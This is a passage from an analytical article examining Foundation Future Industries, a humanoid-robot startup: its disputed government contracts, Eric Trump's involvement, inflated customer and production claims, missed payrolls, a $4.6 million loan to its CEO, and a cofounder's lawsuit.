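LeBlanc told TIME that Foundation was in "very close contact" with the Department of Homeland Security about using Phantoms for patrols along the southern border. In August 2026 Pathak told Fox News about talks and a demonstration. The department said it had no agreement, pilot or active prime contract with Foundation.

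These statements can all be true. The department's statement rules out a trial program but not a meeting or a demonstration, and companies often show products to officials who never buy them. The phrase "prime contract" doesn't exclude a subcontract under another firm, but Pathak's claim was about talks and a demonstration, so there is no reason to assume a subcontract exists.

### Eric Trump and the charge of corruption

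TIME revealed in March that Eric Trump, the president's son, had invested in Foundation and just become its chief strategic adviser. In April, he promoted the $24 million contract on Fox Business, after which Senator Elizabeth Warren called the arrangement "corruption in plain sight." Hoodline's *Eric Trump's Robot Army* (2026), an AI-assisted article, reports that House Democrats asked inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to review contracts tied to the president's family.

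The Deep Dive's *Corruption In Plain Sight* argues that the controversy is more about whether a president's son should promote defense work his father's administration pays for than about whether Foundation won a contract. But the size of the contract matters to Warren's charge, because if the government's direct contracts total $3.22 million, and Boardwalk won some of them before Foundation bought it, there is much less money for anyone to have steered.

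There is also no public evidence that anyone steered the contract to Foundation. The Standing's *Pentagon awards $24M humanoid-robot contract to Foundation Future Industries* (2026), an entry in an anonymous archive of political conflicts of interest, notes that no public reporting had alleged that officials bypassed competitive bidding or directed the contract to the firm. IHMC won its naval contract in an open competition. TIME already reported the $24 million total when it described Trump's appointment as new, though he could have invested before he was appointed.

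Trump would have a conflict of interest even without the $24 million, because he owns part of a company whose value would rise sharply if the Pentagon ordered robots in large numbers, and his father is commander in chief. In February, eWeek reported that Foundation said it was talking with officials tied to the president about a larger military role for its robots, possibly including weapons. If those talks led to an order, the Phase III rules could allow an agency to place it without considering a competitor. An official who wanted to please the president's family might then be able to do so without breaking any procurement rule, and an outsider would find it hard to tell that decision from an honest one.

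Trump stood to gain as an investor if viewers and other investors believed the inflated claim that the Pentagon had just committed $24 million to the Phantom, though he may have believed it himself.

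## Customers, production targets and money

Foundation had overstated its ties to a large customer before. In a June 2024 fundraising document, two months after the company began, it presented General Motors as an investor and its first customer, with a targeted order of $300 million. CNBC obtained the document and described it in an article that NECN republished. Foundation also claimed that GM was letting it collect training data in GM's plants, and wrote, "Our team is in their Mexico factory this week."

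GM denied all of this. Its spokesman, Darryll Harrison, said GM had never had "an agreement of any kind" with Foundation and called any claim to the contrary fabricated. The two companies had met a few times. LeBlanc confirmed GM's account and told CNBC he was embarrassed that the material existed. Pathak didn't respond.

Founders often describe a promising conversation as if it were nearly a deal, which could be a generous explanation for the $300 million. The claim about the Mexican factory is harder to excuse, because whether a team was there that week is a question of fact, and GM said it had allowed no data collection. CNBC did not report who wrote the document. In August Pathak announced that he had raised $11 million, according to American Banker's *Former Synapse CEO raises $11 million for his new robotics startup*. GM's denial had been public for two months by then, so late investors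 could have read it.

### 24,000 vehicles

In July 2026, 刘 reported Foundation's claim that its MK-1 robots had helped produce more than 24,000 vehicles in 2025. Foundation has not named the car maker. Sacra's *Humanoids Win Through Factory Deployments* describes the customer only as an automotive manufacturer that was due to receive the first fleet in April and May 2025. Koetsier's column, which the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC reposted, calls the partner locations "undisclosed."

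According to the timeline on Foundation's website, customer pilots started in December 2024 with a wheeled version of the robot. The entry for September 2025 reads "Phantom takes over production cell." A production cell is a small area of a plant where one step of the work happens. By December, according to the timeline, the robot was building cars 24 hours a day, five days a week, and the entry for that month reads "2 deployed; 10 being deployed."

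Two robots could plausibly have helped produce 24,000 cars. If the cell ran around the clock on weekdays from the start of September to the end of December, it operated for about 2,000 hours and handled 12 cars an hour, which is slow for a car plant. But the figure mostly reflects how many cars the factory made, because a robot that moved one part for each car would have "helped produce" all of them.

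None of the accounts gives the details a buyer would want in order to judge the robot's contribution: what it did to each car, how often a person had to step in, and how many workers the cell still needed. 刘 lists tasks shown in Foundation's videos (picking and moving materials, handing over items and making drinks) but does not say which the robot performed on the production line.

Nobody outside the company appears to have confirmed the claim either. *Chief Designer*, published by the jobs site Simplify, repeats it with the words "Foundation says." Car makers often insist on secrecy about suppliers, particularly when the product replaces workers, so an unnamed customer isn't suspicious in itself. But Foundation named a customer in 2024, and that customer said the relationship did not exist.

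### From 40 robots to 50,000

In late 2025 Foundation planned to build about 40 robots that year, 10,000 in 2026 and another 40,000 in 2027, according to eWeek's *This New Startup Plans to Deploy 50,000 Humanoid Robots by 2027*. On its website, Foundation promised only to "deploy thousands of robots" in 2026.

By July 2026, Pathak was saying that a factory able to make 5,000 Phantoms a year would open in October, and that construction of another would begin early in 2027 and raise annual capacity to 50,000, 刘 reports. Even at full speed from its first day, the October factory would have made only about 1,250 robots by the end of the year, so the new plan amounted to giving up the target of 10,000 for 2026.

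Around 10 robots were in use by mid-September, according to *Forget Robot Workers, This Company Wants to Build Soldiers* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article that ran in Hindustan Times. Nine months earlier, Foundation had listed two as deployed and ten on the way, so the fleet had hardly grown beyond what the company expected at the start of the year. The company may have built more than it deployed, since it also needs robots for testing and demonstrations.

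To reach 50,000 robots by the end of 2027 from there, Foundation would have had to build about 3,200 a month for fifteen and a half months, or more than 100 a day. The October factory could make about 6,250 of them in that time. The second factory would have to make the other 43,700 or so, which would take ten and a half months at full capacity. It would need to reach that capacity by mid-February 2027, within weeks of the start of construction.

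An order for parts gives a better idea of what Foundation was preparing to build. In 2025 it ordered $2.2 million of components from Baro Studio, a South Korean manufacturer, as part of a plan for 100 robots, according to Focal News' *Foundation Cofounder Sues SoMa Robotics Startup, Alleging Fraud and Unpaid Wages* (2026). A hundred would have been a respectable number for a young company and ten times what it had deployed by September 2026, but it was one percent of the company's public target for 2026.

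### What a robot costs and earns

The planned lease of about $100,000 a year is for industrial robots. Pathak said the company would sell defense versions, for reconnaissance and moving materials, to the government for $300,000 each. The Next Web gives a "unit cost" of about $150,000 but doesn't say whether that is Foundation's cost to build a robot or the price to a buyer.

If each robot costs $150,000 to build, Foundation would need eighteen months of rent to recover that, even if the robot never needed repairs. Leasing out ten thousand robots would require $1.5 billion before most of the rent came in. A military sale at $300,000 would recover the cost immediately and leave another $150,000. This gives Foundation a commercial reason to pursue defense buyers, largely separate from Pathak's arguments about saving soldiers.

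The MK-2 is supposed to be cheaper to make because its body parts come from molds. But lower production costs would not have helped much in 2026, when Foundation had so few robots at work. Ten robots at the full lease price bring in $1 million a year, and early customers often pay less than full price.

### Money raised and money sought

Reports about Foundation's finances often mix money that investors had paid with money that Pathak hoped to get. The table separates them.

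| Date | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | $11 million | Raised, in a round led by Tribe Capital |
| Early 2025 | About $10 million | Raised |
| 2025 | $100 million | Sought |
| From January 2026 or earlier | Hundreds of millions of dollars, at a $3 billion valuation | Sought |
| August 2026 | Not disclosed | Short-term loan from an existing investor |
| November 2026 | $150 million | Under consideration by Base Group |

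The first two rows come from Sacra's *Foundation*, which gives a total of about $21 million. The $100 million figure comes from a report by The Information, a technology news site. All Global News' *Ex-Synapse CEO Launches New Robotics Venture* has "$100M Funding" in its headline, but the article says only that Pathak was pursuing the money.

Pathak was asking investors to accept a $3 billion valuation, but no report describes anyone investing at that price. Wilkins (2026), in *Eric Trump’s Robot Soldier Startup Fails to Pay Employees*, nevertheless calls Foundation "a $3.4 billion robot weapons company" and gives no source for the number.

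Foundation has probably raised more than the documented $21 million. Tribe Capital led the 2024 round, but Foundation now describes a different firm, Vosht Capital, as its largest investor. Eric Trump has also invested. Neither Vosht's nor Trump's amount is public. The $21 million would pay for 140 robots at $150,000 each if none of it went to salaries or other expenses.

### Missed paydays

Salaries alone could have used up that money. Simplify lists Foundation as having 51 to 200 employees. If it had 50, and each cost $15,000 a month including taxes and benefits, payroll would be $9 million a year. At that rate, $21 million would last two years and four months with nothing spent on parts or rent.

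Foundation's first reported shortfall came in August 2026, when it paid wages roughly two days late, and could do so only because an investor provided a bridge loan (short-term funding until a larger investment arrives). It then missed its October 30 payroll altogether and had still not paid on November 14, when CNBC broke the story, according to Economy Media's *Eric Trump-Backed Robot Startup Foundation Misses Payroll, CNBC Says* (2026).

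Pathak told employees in an email on November 8 that the delay was "a timing issue, not an existential one." He was counting on Base Group, a South Korean conglomerate that CNBC says has ties to the Trump family. A Base spokesperson confirmed to Reuters that the company was considering an investment, according to *South Korea's Base Group Prepares a $150 Million Lifeline* (Faisal, 2026). The deal had not closed, and on December 3 CNBC reported that Pathak was still looking for the $150 million and another bridge loan in the meantime.

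On November 20 Foundation told its staff that they had lost their health insurance. The cancellation was retroactive to October, so anyone who had seen a doctor since then might have to pay the bill themselves. The company offered temporary cover for November under COBRA, the federal scheme that lets workers keep an employer's insurance at their own expense, and promised to refund the premiums. It said it was signing up a new provider.

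Foundation blamed Rippling, which administered its payroll and benefits. Rippling disputed this in comments to CNBC about clients who can't meet their payroll and benefits obligations (Faisal, 2026, *Eric Trump-Backed Humanoid Startup Foundation Loses Staff Health Benefits*). Foundation later paid a month of back wages, but then missed November's payroll for most workers.

Suppliers had been waiting longer for payment. Baro Studio sued Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court in August for $1.25 million in unpaid manufacturing costs, more than half the value of the parts Foundation had ordered. LeBlanc's complaint alleges that the company owes vendors and creditors a total of about $7 million.

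A smaller debt dates from the previous winter. Foundation dismissed its chief robotics engineer, Brandon Shrewsbury, in December 2025, and in July he asked a court to send his claim for $100,000 in severance and expenses to arbitration. In a February text message included in court documents, Jack Doan, then head of personnel, apologized to him for the delay and said the payment was still waiting for Pathak's approval. The delay could have been slow paperwork, but it shows that Foundation was late with at least one payment six months before the August payroll.

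### The $4.6 million loan

CNBC's November 14 report also said that Foundation had lent Pathak $4.6 million, which people familiar with the matter said he used to buy a home. Economy Media's summary of that report dates the loan to 2024. Later accounts date it to 2025, and Focal News, drawing on court documents, gives August 2025. The court documents are the better evidence, and CNBC's December report also gives 2025, according to *Robot-Soldier Startup Foundation Erupts in Founder Lawsuit as CEO Fires Co-Founder* (Faisal, 2026).

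Pathak was the only board member in August 2025 and authorized the loan himself. He also owns most of the shares. US law bars public companies from making personal loans to their executives, but Foundation is private. A director who approves a loan to himself may still have to show that the loan was fair to the company.

Pathak has told staff the loan is unrelated to Foundation's money troubles. He also says he has put his own money into the company and draws only a nominal salary. If he put in more than he borrowed, he has been a net source of cash, but the reports do not include the amount or timing of his investment.

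The $4.6 million loan equals more than a fifth of the $21 million that Foundation is known to have raised. On the assumptions above, it would pay 50 people for six months, or 100 people for three. Getting it back in October would have covered the missed paydays, but not a factory or all of the $7 million that LeBlanc says the company owes. Pathak has a stronger case if he means that the failure to close a funding round caused the crisis, but the loan still left the company with less money to pay its staff.

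### LeBlanc's dismissal and lawsuit

LeBlanc wanted Pathak to repay the loan to ease the shortage, and he asked Foundation's in-house lawyer for the paperwork. Pathak fired him on November 25. Five days later the company dismissed the four employees in Los Angeles who reported to LeBlanc, and Pathak said it was moving their work to San Francisco.

LeBlanc sued Pathak and the company in Los Angeles County Superior Court on December 2. He alleges wrongful termination, whistleblower retaliation, defamation and unpaid wages. The complaint calls Pathak a "serial fraudster" and alleges that he hid the loan from investors, including during fundraising. One of its headings reads, "Pathak treats Foundation's money as his own." No court has ruled on these allegations.

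Foundation Future Industries gave a different reason for the dismissal in its December 7 press release, saying that it had fired LeBlanc "for cause, following an internal investigation into documented conduct during his tenure," and that it was confident in its defense. Business Insider reviewed the complaint and reported that the company accused LeBlanc in the termination letter of "embezzlement, misappropriation or fraud" but named no specific incident. He denies the accusations.

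LeBlanc was dismissed after he had asked for the loan documents, which helps his case. The timing does not settle the dispute, since an employer can have valid grounds for dismissing someone who is also making awkward requests. Foundation would strengthen its position by saying what he did and who investigated it. CNBC reported on December 3 that Pathak was the only director. If that was also true in November, no one else on the board could have supervised an inquiry into his main critic.

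LeBlanc has his own financial interest in the dispute. He says the firing puts his shares at risk, and a finding that Foundation had no cause to dismiss him could be worth a lot of money to him if Base or anyone else invests. He also stayed for more than two years after telling CNBC that the GM material embarrassed him, and he helped promote the Ukraine trial he later backed away from. His claims about the loan are easier to trust than his opinion of Pathak's character, because the loan should have left bank records and a signed agreement.

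The third founder, Sethi, has also left. Accounts of his departure don't include a reason. His venture firm, Tribe Capital, remains one of Foundation's lead investors, so he may still benefit if the company survives.

### The new directors

Foundation named two new directors in its December 7 release. Dmitriy Chebotarev runs Vosht Capital, the largest investor. Richie Mathews, the chief revenue officer of a company called Joy, will oversee finance and lead the search for a permanent chief financial officer. Foundation also named Matt Westbrook, a shareholder who spent 17 years in government, and Brian Hibbeln, a former senior Pentagon official, as advisers on defense strategy.

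Chebotarev said the board was "unified in support of CEO Sankaet Pathak." Pathak called the previous six months "the hardest a company can face." The release doesn't mention the unpaid wages, Base Group or any new investment. It refers to a "production and deployment roadmap" but doesn't state how many robots have been built, ordered or planned, or whether the October factory opened.

Mathews said his priorities included "building confidence with our partners, vendors, and suppliers" and adding independent directors. Much of the company's money came from Vosht, so Chebotarev has a strong reason to watch how Pathak spends it. But Pathak owned most of the shares when CNBC reported on the dispute, and a majority shareholder can usually replace directors who oppose him.
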